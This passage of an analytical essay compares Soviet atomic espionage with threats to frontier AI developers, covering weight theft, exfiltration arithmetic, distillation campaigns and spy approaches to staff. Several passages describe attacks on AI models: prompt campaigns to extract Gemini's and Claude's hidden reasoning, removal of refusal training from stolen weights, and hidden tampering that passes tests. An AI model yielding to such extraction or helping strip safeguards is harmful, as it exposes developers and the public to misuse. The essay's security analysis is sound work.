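Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the companies could protect themselves much better and "should frankly be required to", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. A government requirement that applied to every American developer would at least stop them from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting security, but foreign competitors could still move faster. Money and rules also wouldn't be enough for the highest level of protection, since some of the measures that RAND recommended in 2024 against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

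In a state programme, one authority bears both the harms and the benefits of its decisions, but it can still choose speed over security. Groves had no shareholders to please, yet he put speed first when he cleared Oppenheimer. The leaders of a modern project meant to beat China would face a similar temptation.

### How well protected are the companies now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insider threats. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

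Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' security, supported the assessment on the record. She said neither company was "even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level each would need against China. According to Gupta, she thought that to improve their protection, the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These steps could slow the companies' work, and she wanted the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and expertise.

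Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that it discloses little about its security to avoid helping attackers, according to Khaleej Times. RAND and OpenAI had not answered Reuters' questions by publication. Anthropic's objection is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, because an outsider could easily miss a secret control or credit the company with one that works badly.

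The broader finding also has support outside RAND. Anthropic's own August 2026 report, as ai.rud.is describes it, says that ASL-3 is meant to hold against cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. The standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, or governments that use new chains of previously unknown software flaws. The company said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet withstand such attackers. SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, so the exclusion of sophisticated insiders fits fairly well with a rating just below SL3. The public evidence for OpenAI's rating is thinner, consisting mainly of the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement.

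Protection has improved since 2024, at least at Anthropic. RAND found that year that companies had not widely adopted any of its priority measures, which included limiting who could reach the weights and running programmes against insider threats. Anthropic now uses more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, according to its announcement of its ASL-3 protections. The August report describes ten controls, but the public version omits the caveats on six without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the most important ones work.

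Anthropic expects defending against attackers to get harder because it is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and it thinks attackers are improving faster than defences. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not.

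## How does stealing model weights differ from stealing a bomb design?

A thief who steals a frontier model's weights gets a finished product, whereas the Soviets needed four more years to build a bomb from a stolen design. That makes weights more tempting to steal than a bomb design, although a stolen model may soon lose value as newer models surpass it.

### What did the spies supply?

Roughly 10,000 pages reached Moscow, but the historian Michael Gordin, speaking to the Carnegie Council (2010), counted only about 1,000 as very pertinent. Fuchs and Hall both reported that a plutonium bomb can't use the simplest design, a point in those pages that Gordin called crucial.

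The simplest bomb design, the gun type, fires one piece of uranium into another to form a critical mass, the amount that will sustain a chain reaction. It needs uranium that is mostly the rare uranium-235, which is very hard to separate. Plutonium is easier to get, because a reactor makes it from the common kind of uranium, which makes up over 99% of natural uranium. But plutonium splits spontaneously, often enough to set off the chain reaction before a gun can bring the two pieces together, so the bomb fizzles. The implosion design avoids this by using explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium very fast from all sides. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so doubling the plutonium's density cuts the amount needed to a quarter.

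Soviet physicists could not have discovered the problem with plutonium by experiment at the time because they had none to test, as Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Getting the design from two sources also made a trick less likely. If Beria had seen a one in five chance that each source was a plant, and the two chances were independent, the chance that both were plants would have been one in 25. Beria was suspicious, though, and might have objected that the Americans could be running both sources as part of the same deception.

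Historians disagree about how much detail the spies gave. Gordin says Fuchs and Hall conveyed the basic idea of implosion, without formulas, and left the Soviets to work out the rest. Holloway says Fuchs supplied "a rather detailed description" of the bomb. The designer Iulii Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Copying a bomb takes more than a basic idea, so Holloway's account of the design seems better. Gordin's point applies better to the factories, because he says none of the stolen documents showed how big the plants had to be.

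### The Smyth Report

The American government published a good deal of what the Soviets needed. On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The rule was to include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself in one or two years.

Gordin thinks people overrate the spies partly because they forget how much was public. He says the Soviets could learn from open sources how many plants to build, in what order the processes ran and what the factory workers needed to know. They translated this material and distributed it widely, but only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the spies' papers, and they had to sign for them. A published book was more useful than a secret file for building an industry because thousands of engineers could learn from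 the book.

*Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes Szilard's complaint that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". In the same set of reviews of Gordin's book, the historian Barton Bernstein finds it unclear how far the report sped up the Soviet bomb, because much of the Soviet record is still secret. The most valuable disclosure came from the bombing of Hiroshima, not from a document. It proved that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

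### What did the Soviets still have to build?

The Soviet project's worst shortage was uranium. During the war Kurchatov had asked the Americans for eight tons each of uranium oxide and uranium salts under Lend-Lease. Groves worried that a refusal would give his project away, so he sent 1,000 pounds of salts and two pounds of metal. The shipment helped with experiments, but it was a small fraction of what Kurchatov had requested. According to Gordin, Groves meanwhile secured 97% of the world's known uranium deposits. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its supply would come from.

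After Germany surrendered, Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. If so, this one lucky find saved perhaps a third to a half as much time as Holloway thinks the spies did. In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany. According to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were involved in the project by 1951, and about half of them were mining uranium or prospecting for it.

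The Soviet plants also had problems. Kurchatov first promised bombs for 1947, but a fault closed the first production reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Stolen documents could not replace the work of building and running these plants, and spies could not steal enough finished material for a bomb. Nunn May gave the Soviets a sample of enriched uranium, but it weighed 162 micrograms. The MAUD committee estimated that a bomb needed 25 pounds, about 70 million times as much.

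### How much time did espionage save?

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. By that estimate, espionage shortened Stalin's crash programme from six or seven years to four.

Holloway's figure is a historian's judgement, but the date when the Soviets got enriched uranium is a rough check on it. He says their first bomb would have been a gun type if they had got enriched uranium sooner. Without the stolen implosion design, they could therefore have tested a gun-type bomb from about 1951. They could have tested a bomb earlier only if they had worked out implosion themselves. Spies also passed on data about separating uranium, so without any espionage the gun-type bomb might have come later than 1951.

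Gordin doubts that espionage saved the Soviets any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, his book on the end of the American atomic monopoly, he points to the work of checking what the spies sent. Beria set up parallel laboratories to check the stolen data repeatedly, and kept a separate group of German scientists working on a bomb as a backup. Gordin accepts that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty, but he thinks the Soviets would probably have succeeded "in not much longer" with public information alone.

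How much time a spy's tip saves depends on whether the designs can be tested at the same time. Suppose three designs look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a year to test. A single laboratory that tries them in turn will need one, two or three years, or two on average. If a spy identifies the right design, the laboratory still has to spend a year testing it, but it saves a year on average and avoids any risk of needing three. If three laboratories can test all three designs at once, the tip saves no time, only the work of testing the two that fail.

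Gordin's doubt is therefore strongest where the Soviets had the resources to try every approach in parallel. After 1945 they pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. But good physicists, uranium and plutonium were scarce in the early years, so a reliable tip probably saved time as well as worry. Holloway's estimate of two to three years saved may be a little high, but the saving was probably more than zero.

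The people involved in the Soviet bomb project had reputations to defend. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected the claim that Soviet intelligence, not Soviet physicists, had produced the first Soviet bomb. But Mark Kramer, a Cold War specialist at Harvard, said that espionage had kept the scientists off false leads and had helped them "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge" (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). Most of the scientists believed they had done it alone, because Kurchatov had hidden where his ideas came from. They may have done nearly all the work and still finished sooner because of the spies.

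### Why is a weights file a finished product?

A developer needs computing power, a huge amount of text and other data, and good training methods to produce a set of weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without needing any of these to train it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, of RAND, cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old now, and he said costs were rising rapidly.

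Running a model costs far less than training it. Nevo put the cost at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At half a cent, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending as much as GPT-4 cost to train. A thief of the bomb design had no such advantage, because the expense lay in making the plutonium, which the thief still had to pay for.

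The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company can watch how customers use its model and cut them off, but it can't watch a copy on someone else's computers. The company trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a modest amount of further training.

The file is small by the standards of modern networks. Take a model with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights, and suppose each takes 8 bits to store:

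- 1 trillion parameters × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A connection of one gigabit per second, which many offices have, could carry the whole model out in an afternoon. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the time but would usually make the model somewhat worse. But if a company let only one megabit per second leave the computers that hold the weights, the copy would take about three months, which would give guards far longer to notice.

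For a human spy, though, a terabyte is a lot of data. At 3,000 characters a page, the text of all 10,000 pages of atomic documents would fit in 30 megabytes, about one 33,000th of the size of this model. Fuchs could memorise the main features of the plutonium bomb, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A thief therefore needs a machine connection or a storage device to take the weights, and a company can concentrate its security on those.

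### What does a thief of weights still need?

Nevo listed two other requirements and called them "small potatoes" compared with training a model from scratch. The thief may need to know the model's exact architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights don't always fully reveal. The thief also needs people who understand machine learning well enough to get the model running, and a state that already trains its own models has such people.

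The thief also needs chips, and the number depends on how he wants to use the model. If one chip holds 100 gigabytes, the weights of the one-terabyte model fill ten chips, and the computation needs some extra memory. A small group could rent or buy that many. But a state that wanted 10,000 copies working at once would need 100,000 chips, or fewer if one copy could handle several jobs. The same theft could therefore give a criminal gang nearly everything it wanted but leave a government without enough chips to change its economy.

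A model also works better with good software to give it tools, break long jobs into steps and manage what information it sees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count such techniques as algorithmic insights, along with ways to make a model run faster and more cheaply. A thief who took only the weights would have to write this software or use public versions, and might get noticeably worse results than the developer.

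The hardest thing to steal is the ability to build the next model. A thief can adapt the weights to new tasks and study them for clues to some of the methods behind them, but he can't learn from them about the failed experiments, the data choices or the judgement of the people who trained the model. The Soviets gained this kind of knowledge by building their own industry, which left them able to make more and better bombs, whereas someone who copies a file skips that work and the learning that comes with it.

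### How do the prizes compare?

| Property | Bomb design | Model weights | Algorithmic insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | One person could carry it on paper or in memory | A perfect copy in hours, but only by machine | Often a few lines of code or a short talk |
| Testing whether it is genuine | Build a bomb and explode it | Run the model | Train a model with it, at least a small one |
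| Dependence on scarce industry | Very high: uranium, reactors and plants | A few chips for one copy, very many for wide use | High: chips to train a model, then chips to run it |
| Loss of value | Slow | Fast if the thief is close behind | From weeks to years |

Testing mattered a great deal in the 1940s because Beria trusted hardly anyone. At one plant he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he knew that a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel its warmth, and Beria replied that somebody might have heated it. Holloway also told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that, just after the 1949 test, Beria drove over to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked whether the two had looked the same.

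A thief could usually check a stolen model quickly by giving it a few hundred hard problems and comparing its answers with those of the developer's public product. A decoy would fail this test unless it was itself a good model. Hidden tampering would be harder to find, because a model could do well on every test and still misbehave in some rare situation chosen by its makers. A cautious intelligence service might therefore keep a stolen model away from its most sensitive work. But it would mostly avoid the long rechecking on which Gordin bases his doubt, so stealing weights should save a larger share of development time than the atomic thefts did.

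Dependence on uranium and dependence on chips are more alike than they first appear, because in both cases a stolen secret can make a scarce resource less of an obstacle. Groves tried to keep the bomb from other countries by buying up uranium. The stolen implosion design helped the Soviets get past that barrier because it let them use plutonium and avoid enrichment, which they were struggling with. Better training methods similarly make a shortage of chips less of an obstacle, so a country that can't buy enough chips has an extra reason to steal those methods.

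### How fast does a stolen model lose its value?

A bomb design from 1945 still made a good bomb in 1949, but a four-year-old model would be of little use to a country trying to keep up with the leaders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train would cost about $125 million to match two years later, even if chips became no cheaper.

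The thief's own progress matters more than the calendar. Lead time is how long he would need to reach the leader's present position without stealing anything, and it caps the head start a theft can give him:

*usable head start = lead time − age of the model when stolen − time taken to put it to work*

The most capable states have the best chance of stealing a model, but they may gain less from one stolen model than weaker states would. Suppose a Chinese developer trails the leader by six months, steals a model two months after the leader finished it, and needs a month to get it running. It then has the model three months before it could have built an equivalent itself. A country two years behind would gain 21 months from the same theft.

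Models whose developers publish the weights further reduce the gain from theft, since anyone can download them. If the best free model is only a few months behind, a thief risks a diplomatic crisis for a few months' lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, had narrowed the gap enough by early 2025 that its models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks. Getting there took more than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported spending on computing power for the final training run of one model. That sum left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

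Public benchmarks can also understate what there is to steal. They compare released products, but a spy would go for the best model on the developer's computers. Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", for example, was ahead of anything its customers could use. Lead time should be measured from models like that one, which makes it longer than public scores suggest.

Nevo said that whether newer models would soon make a stolen one worthless depends on what the thief wants. In a long competition between countries, a stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, though he thought the theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. He worried more about somebody using a model to do something terrible, because a model capable of that stays dangerous even after better ones appear.

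Hacking skills are a special case because their value falls as defenders fix the flaws a model can find in widely used software. If the developer gives defenders early access through a limited release, each month of repairs leaves the thief less to exploit. A theft in the first weeks could therefore do great harm, even if the thief's own model would have caught up within months. Help with a biological weapon would probably keep its value longer, since governments can't protect people from a pathogen as quickly as developers can patch software.

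A model that speeds up AI research can turn a short lead into a large gap in capability. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and has just built a model that makes its researchers five times as fast. The follower, still working at the old pace, needs six months to build the same model. In that time the leader does 30 months' worth of work at the old pace, so the gap in capability grows from six months' worth of work to 30, even though the follower is still six months behind by the calendar.

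If the follower steals the model on the first day and has enough chips to use it equally well, both sides do 30 months' worth of work and the gap stays at six months' worth, which takes just over a month at the new speed. The factor of five is invented, but any large speed-up has the same effect. This calculation supports Thiergart and colleagues' argument that states will want models most as developers come close to automating AI research. The result also depends heavily on chips, since a thief who could use the model only half as much as the leader would still fall behind, though more slowly than without the theft.

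Except in these cases, a stolen model benefits a state only temporarily. To keep up, the state has to steal each new generation, so lasting access to a developer's systems is worth much more than a single copied file. The Soviets, by contrast, needed to steal the plutonium bomb design only once. Because model weights lose value quickly, each theft may bring a smaller reward, but states may still attempt more thefts as a result.

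### Algorithmic insights are closer to atomic secrets

An idea about how to train models resembles the implosion design more than a weights file does. A person can carry either one, but the recipient has to test it and needs an industry to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same contrast between insights and weights, though they don't compare them to the bomb. A thief can run stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen insight lets him build models only if he has the chips, data and engineers. If he lacks them, he can still pass the insight to someone who has them.

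A stolen insight can remain useful through many generations of stolen weights. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and did much to make chatbots usable. Anyone who had stolen the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

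Insights differ greatly in how easily they leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask how complex an insight is, how many staff need it, where it is kept and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal, but the attention mechanism used in nearly all of today's language models is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a telephone call. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

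Some insights become apparent once a product is released. The study describes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as a concept that outsiders easily noticed and reverse-engineered. The product showed rivals that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima showed the Soviets that an atomic bomb worked. A developer can't sell such a model without revealing that the approach works, but it can still hide how it trained the model.

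The study lists 44 ways to obtain insights, in nine categories. The total is a poor guide to how likely a theft is, because it depends on how finely one divides the methods, and some are far easier than others. The ratings behind the list are more informative. RAND consulted 20 specialists around a workshop in May 2025, and they rated methods that use people, along with weaknesses in staffing and procedure, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the leading states. Staff can also give insights away by accident, in a conference talk or at a party. The ratings are judgments of feasibility rather than counts of real cases, but they fit the experience of the 1940s, when people carried the best secrets out of Los Alamos.

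The study's five insight security levels match the five attacker classes. They build on the levels for weights, because stolen weights can expose some of the methods used to make them. A company may still set different targets for the two. If it thinks that spies mainly want the weights, it could protect those against standard operations by leading state agencies (level 4) and its insights only against professional opportunists (level 2). The comparison with the bomb gives some reason to doubt this plan, because a rival with plenty of chips and engineers might well prefer the insights. Such a rival is in roughly the position of the Soviet Union in 1946, which was building an industry and had good scientists to use what its spies brought.

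Some insights lose value faster than atomic secrets. Several companies are working on the same problems, their researchers change jobs, and some of them publish, so a rival may find the same thing within weeks. RAND researchers think other insights will stay valuable for years. A spy can't always tell which ones will last, and the company probably can't either.

### Does scaling make espionage less important?

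Stolen ideas would help a rival less if AI progress came mainly from scale, meaning larger models, more data and more chips. Some people conclude from the atomic case that spying in general would then matter less.

The argument is partly right about ideas. If two countries know the same methods and one has ten times the chips, the other can't close the gap by reading its rival's documents. But the figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't suggest that scale is nearly everything. They estimate that computing power for frontier training grows about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add a gain of about threefold, which together multiply effective computing power by about 15. Algorithms account for about two fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to compare factors that multiply. A rival that missed a year of algorithmic progress would need about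 three times the chips to compensate.

Scale also creates secrets. Making thousands of chips work together as one machine takes engineering knowledge that isn't in textbooks, and the files Linwei Ding copied from Google were about that engineering. Such knowledge takes more pages to record than a single idea, but 10,000 pages from the Manhattan Project also included a lot of detailed engineering.

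The larger problem is that the argument covers only the theft of ideas, not of the trained model. The more a developer spends on chips and data, the more a thief saves by stealing the resulting weights. If scale explained all progress, a stolen training method would be worth almost nothing, but the weights would hold the entire value of a training run costing billions. The atomic equivalent of stealing them would have been copying the plutonium itself, which no spy could do.

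A state with few chips can run a stolen model on a modest scale, but it can't train the model's successor, so it falls behind again within a year or two. If scale drives progress, then states should care more about a developer's weights than its ideas, and those with the fewest chips will have to keep stealing new weights to keep up.

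## What do known attacks on AI developers show about rising pressure?

Rival developers have put more effort into copying American AI models as the models have improved. The best evidence is distillation. Much less is public about what spies and hackers have done, and most of the figures in the press could rise just because companies have become better at noticing attacks.

### Distillation campaigns

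In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

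To distil a model this way, a developer sends it a huge number of similar tasks and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work, as DeepSeek did with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, against 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. These counts roughly measure effort, but they are a worse measure of what each developer gained, because some answers improve a model far more than others.

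MiniMax's behaviour is the clearest sign that attackers move to more capable models as they appear. Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The KGB took almost two years to respond to the British reports on the bomb, but it had to find people first. MiniMax already had working accounts and only had to change which model it queried.

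The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported came later. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, described a letter to two senators in which the company accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 640,000 a day, and the total is more than twice MiniMax's. The operators used almost 25,000 accounts, about as many as the three earlier campaigns combined, so the average number of exchanges per account was higher.

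Part of this growth may come from Anthropic getting better at detecting distillation. The company said in February that it was building better detection tools, and it did not give the dates needed to compare daily rates with those of the earlier campaigns. Anthropic also has a stake in the issue, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, since copying a model on this scale takes advanced chips. But Anthropic also hopes to go public, and it has little to gain from telling investors that rivals can copy its product.

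On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, the four that Anthropic had accused plus StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million for a training run, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

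The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that US agencies allege DeepSeek's campaigns began in late 2024, Moonshot's in mid-2025, and Alibaba's and StepFun's in late 2025, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens by the middle of 2026. If these dates are right, more companies took up distillation as American models improved. But the agencies can date only the activity they know about, so some of the companies may have started earlier.

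China rejects these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the progress of Chinese AI, and foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited that progress to China's own strength in science and technology, CNN reported. Neither statement, as reported, addressed particular accounts or companies. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check the records behind these claims, but OpenAI and Google also reported distillation in February. The campaigns very likely took place, but it's less certain that they were as important to Chinese progress as American officials say.

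### Is distillation espionage?

Distillation counts towards espionage pressure, which includes the efforts of commercial rivals. It fits less well with the everyday meaning of espionage, which is a state secretly obtaining secrets. An AI developer sells its models' answers to any customer it accepts, so the answers aren't secret. Unauthorised distillers deceive the developer about who they are and what they want the answers for. American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation on this scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), and Google offers its customers tools for distilling models with permission.

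Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning are closer to spying, because the attacker wants something the developer has chosen not to sell. Developers of reasoning models typically show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, the reasoning behind answers that were already complete.

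The Chinese government's role in the campaigns is unclear. The American agencies said only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about a campaign without having ordered it or received anything from it. Press reports sometimes don't make this distinction. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had accused "China-backed actors", but the White House memo, as quoted by Lawfare, refers to foreign entities "principally based in China".

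Chinese developers also have an obvious commercial reason to distil American models, whatever their government wants. The campaigns are therefore good evidence of pressure from rivals, but we can infer little from them about how highly Chinese intelligence ranks AI developers as targets. Google's experience supports this, since it attributed the attempts on Gemini to researchers and private companies around the world.

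### Does distillation replace the theft of weights?

Google's researchers think distillation can make a break-in unnecessary. A thief used to have to enter a company's network to steal its technology, but a rival can now copy some of a model's abilities through the same connection that paying customers use. Anthropic assumed a similar trade-off in August when it warned that blocking distillation makes theft more attractive.

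This is convincing for a company that wants a cheaper competing product, but less so for an intelligence service, because distillation copies only the abilities that a model displays to customers, and usually not all of them. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, so an unreleased model such as Anthropic's "Model 2" would remain worth stealing. But restricting who can use a model doesn't always prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) disclosed one illicit distillation case involving the company's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos.

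Distillation can also reduce what a thief gains from stealing weights, because it narrows the thief's gap with the leader. If a Chinese developer trails by six months and has a stolen model running three months after the leader finished it, the theft gains the developer three months. If distillation had already cut the gap to four months, the same theft would gain it only one month.

The size of the campaigns is slightly reassuring about whether model weights have been stolen. A company that had Claude's weights could generate as many answers as its chips allowed and would not need 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Alibaba's alleged campaign therefore suggests that Alibaba did not have the weights. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence, which might keep a stolen model to itself. In the Soviet atomic project, Kurchatov could not tell his own colleagues that the papers from Soviet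 spies existed.

### Approaches to staff

On 2 December 2026 The New York Times reported that foreign spies were targeting leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. It relied on court records and over 20 interviews with security specialists, company staff and people who used to work in law enforcement. The threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026).

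In a honey trap, a spy seduces or befriends someone to get at secrets. A member of Google's security team said that suspected cases had nearly doubled in the past year and that many involved staff in the AI division, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley*, an Italian summary of the newspaper's report. This is one employee's estimate, and the summary gives no number for either year, so the rise could have been from five cases to nine or from 50 to 90.

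In one case, a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym. She said she came from a town near his hometown in California and loved climbing, as he did. He declined her invitation to dinner. The next day he ran into her again near his hotel, grew suspicious and told Google's security team, which later said she was very probably a spy.

Google learned of this approach because it failed. If the engineer had found the woman convincing, he would have had no reason to report her, so a count of reported honey traps misses the ones that worked. The count can also include innocent people. Two people who meet in a gym and then near a hotel may be staying in the same area, and the published account doesn't include Google's reasons for concluding that she was a spy.

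Training also makes the trend harder to read. AI companies now teach their staff to recognise honey traps, as The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reported in October. Suppose spies approach 20 employees of a company every year. If training raises the share who notice and report the approach from 30% to 55%, the company's count of suspected cases will nearly double, from 6 to 11, even though the spies' effort has stayed the same.

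Prosecutions of insiders are too few to show a trend, and neither the Ding nor the Alfozan case has established that a foreign government was involved. Some cases at technology companies also have little to do with the value of AI. In October, American authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, which makes data analysis software. Investigators think he was acting for Russia and that the motive was the company's support for Ukraine.

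### Intrusions

Google's researchers reported in February that they had seen no direct attacks on frontier models during 2025 by the state hacking groups they track. In September they reported that attackers ranging from state spies to extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026).

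The two statements don't establish a sharp rise, because the February one is about frontier models, while the September one also covers AI research and models at universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. Google's investigators worked on several cases in which extortionists had stolen models, source code and prompts from technology, healthcare and media companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One healthcare company lost drug research and a model of its own. These thefts are evidence that criminals now expect victims to pay over stolen AI models, but a hospital's model is a much easier and less valuable target than the weights of Claude or GPT.

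Google's main example of state espionage is a Chinese group that it calls UNC6508, which has sought AI research from academic, medical and military institutions in North America. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that the group was active from September 2023 to November 2025, went undetected for more than a year, and also looked for defence intelligence, military strategy and medical research. An analyst who dates the campaign by its discovery will count it as part of a recent surge, although much of the spying took place earlier.

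Delays like this can make the number of known attacks rise each year even when pressure is constant. Suppose that spies penetrate ten organisations every year, and that each penetration still hidden has a 10% chance of becoming public in any given year. On average, one will become public in the first year, 1.9 in the second and about four in the fifth, because the number of hidden cases keeps growing.

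Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-linked state group that used Claude in its hacking operations. The company found more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, mostly government ministries, defence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The hackers were especially interested in Ukraine and military drones. Anthropic listed no AI developer among the targets. This is only one group, with a war to support, and hackers targeting Anthropic would have good reason not to plan the attack using Claude. Still, the report suggests that AI developers compete for spies' attention with targets that matter more to a government at the moment.

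Outsiders know of few thefts of model weights, as Reuters remarked when it reported on Representative Ro Khanna's letters on the subject.

### Why do the counts mislead?

Some writers use national figures to support the claim that spying on AI developers is rising. The most common come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies and universities that hold American security clearances. It identified about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology from these organizations in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 2,700 a year earlier. But the number of reports of suspicious contacts it received fell from about 32,000 to 22,000 over the same period.

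Attempts rose 7% while reports fell 31%, so the figures can support either side of the argument over whether spying is growing. If the agency finds the attempts by sifting the reports, the share of reports it judged to be real attempts rose from about 8% to 13%. That could mean that staff stopped reporting trivial contacts, the agency got better at sifting, or spies became more active. The figures for attempts and reports both cover more than AI developers, and include attempts on military technology unrelated to AI.

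| Figure | Change | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected honey traps at Google | Nearly doubled in a year | Training leads staff to report more |
| Foreign attempts on cleared organisations | 2,700 to 2,900 | The agency identifies more of them |
| Reports of suspicious contacts | 32,000 to 22,000 | Staff report fewer trivial contacts |
| Counterintelligence arrests, according to the White House | Up 42% in 2025 | The government pursues more cases |
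| Largest distillation campaign Anthropic had reported | 13 million to 28.8 million exchanges | Anthropic detects more |

Arrests depend heavily on what the government chooses to do. The White House cited the 42% rise as a measure of its own effort, in answer to criticism that it had neglected technology theft. Publicity can also affect whom people suspect. In November 2026 three House committee chairmen publicly described a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive as a reported Chinese intelligence asset. The chief executive told Congress that he did not believe she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated. True or not, the allegation probably made many people in the industry think again about someone they had met.

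Distillation is the exception in the table because Anthropic can observe much of it directly. The requests arrive on the company's own computers, and it keeps records that it can search again when it learns what to look for. A developer has no similar record of whom its employees meet outside work.

### How long did the Los Alamos spies stay hidden?

Groves's security force caught no spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein notes that for the first five years of the atomic age, nobody discussing the laboratory would have mentioned spies. Anyone judging the espionage pressure on Los Alamos in 1945 by the known cases would have concluded that there was none.

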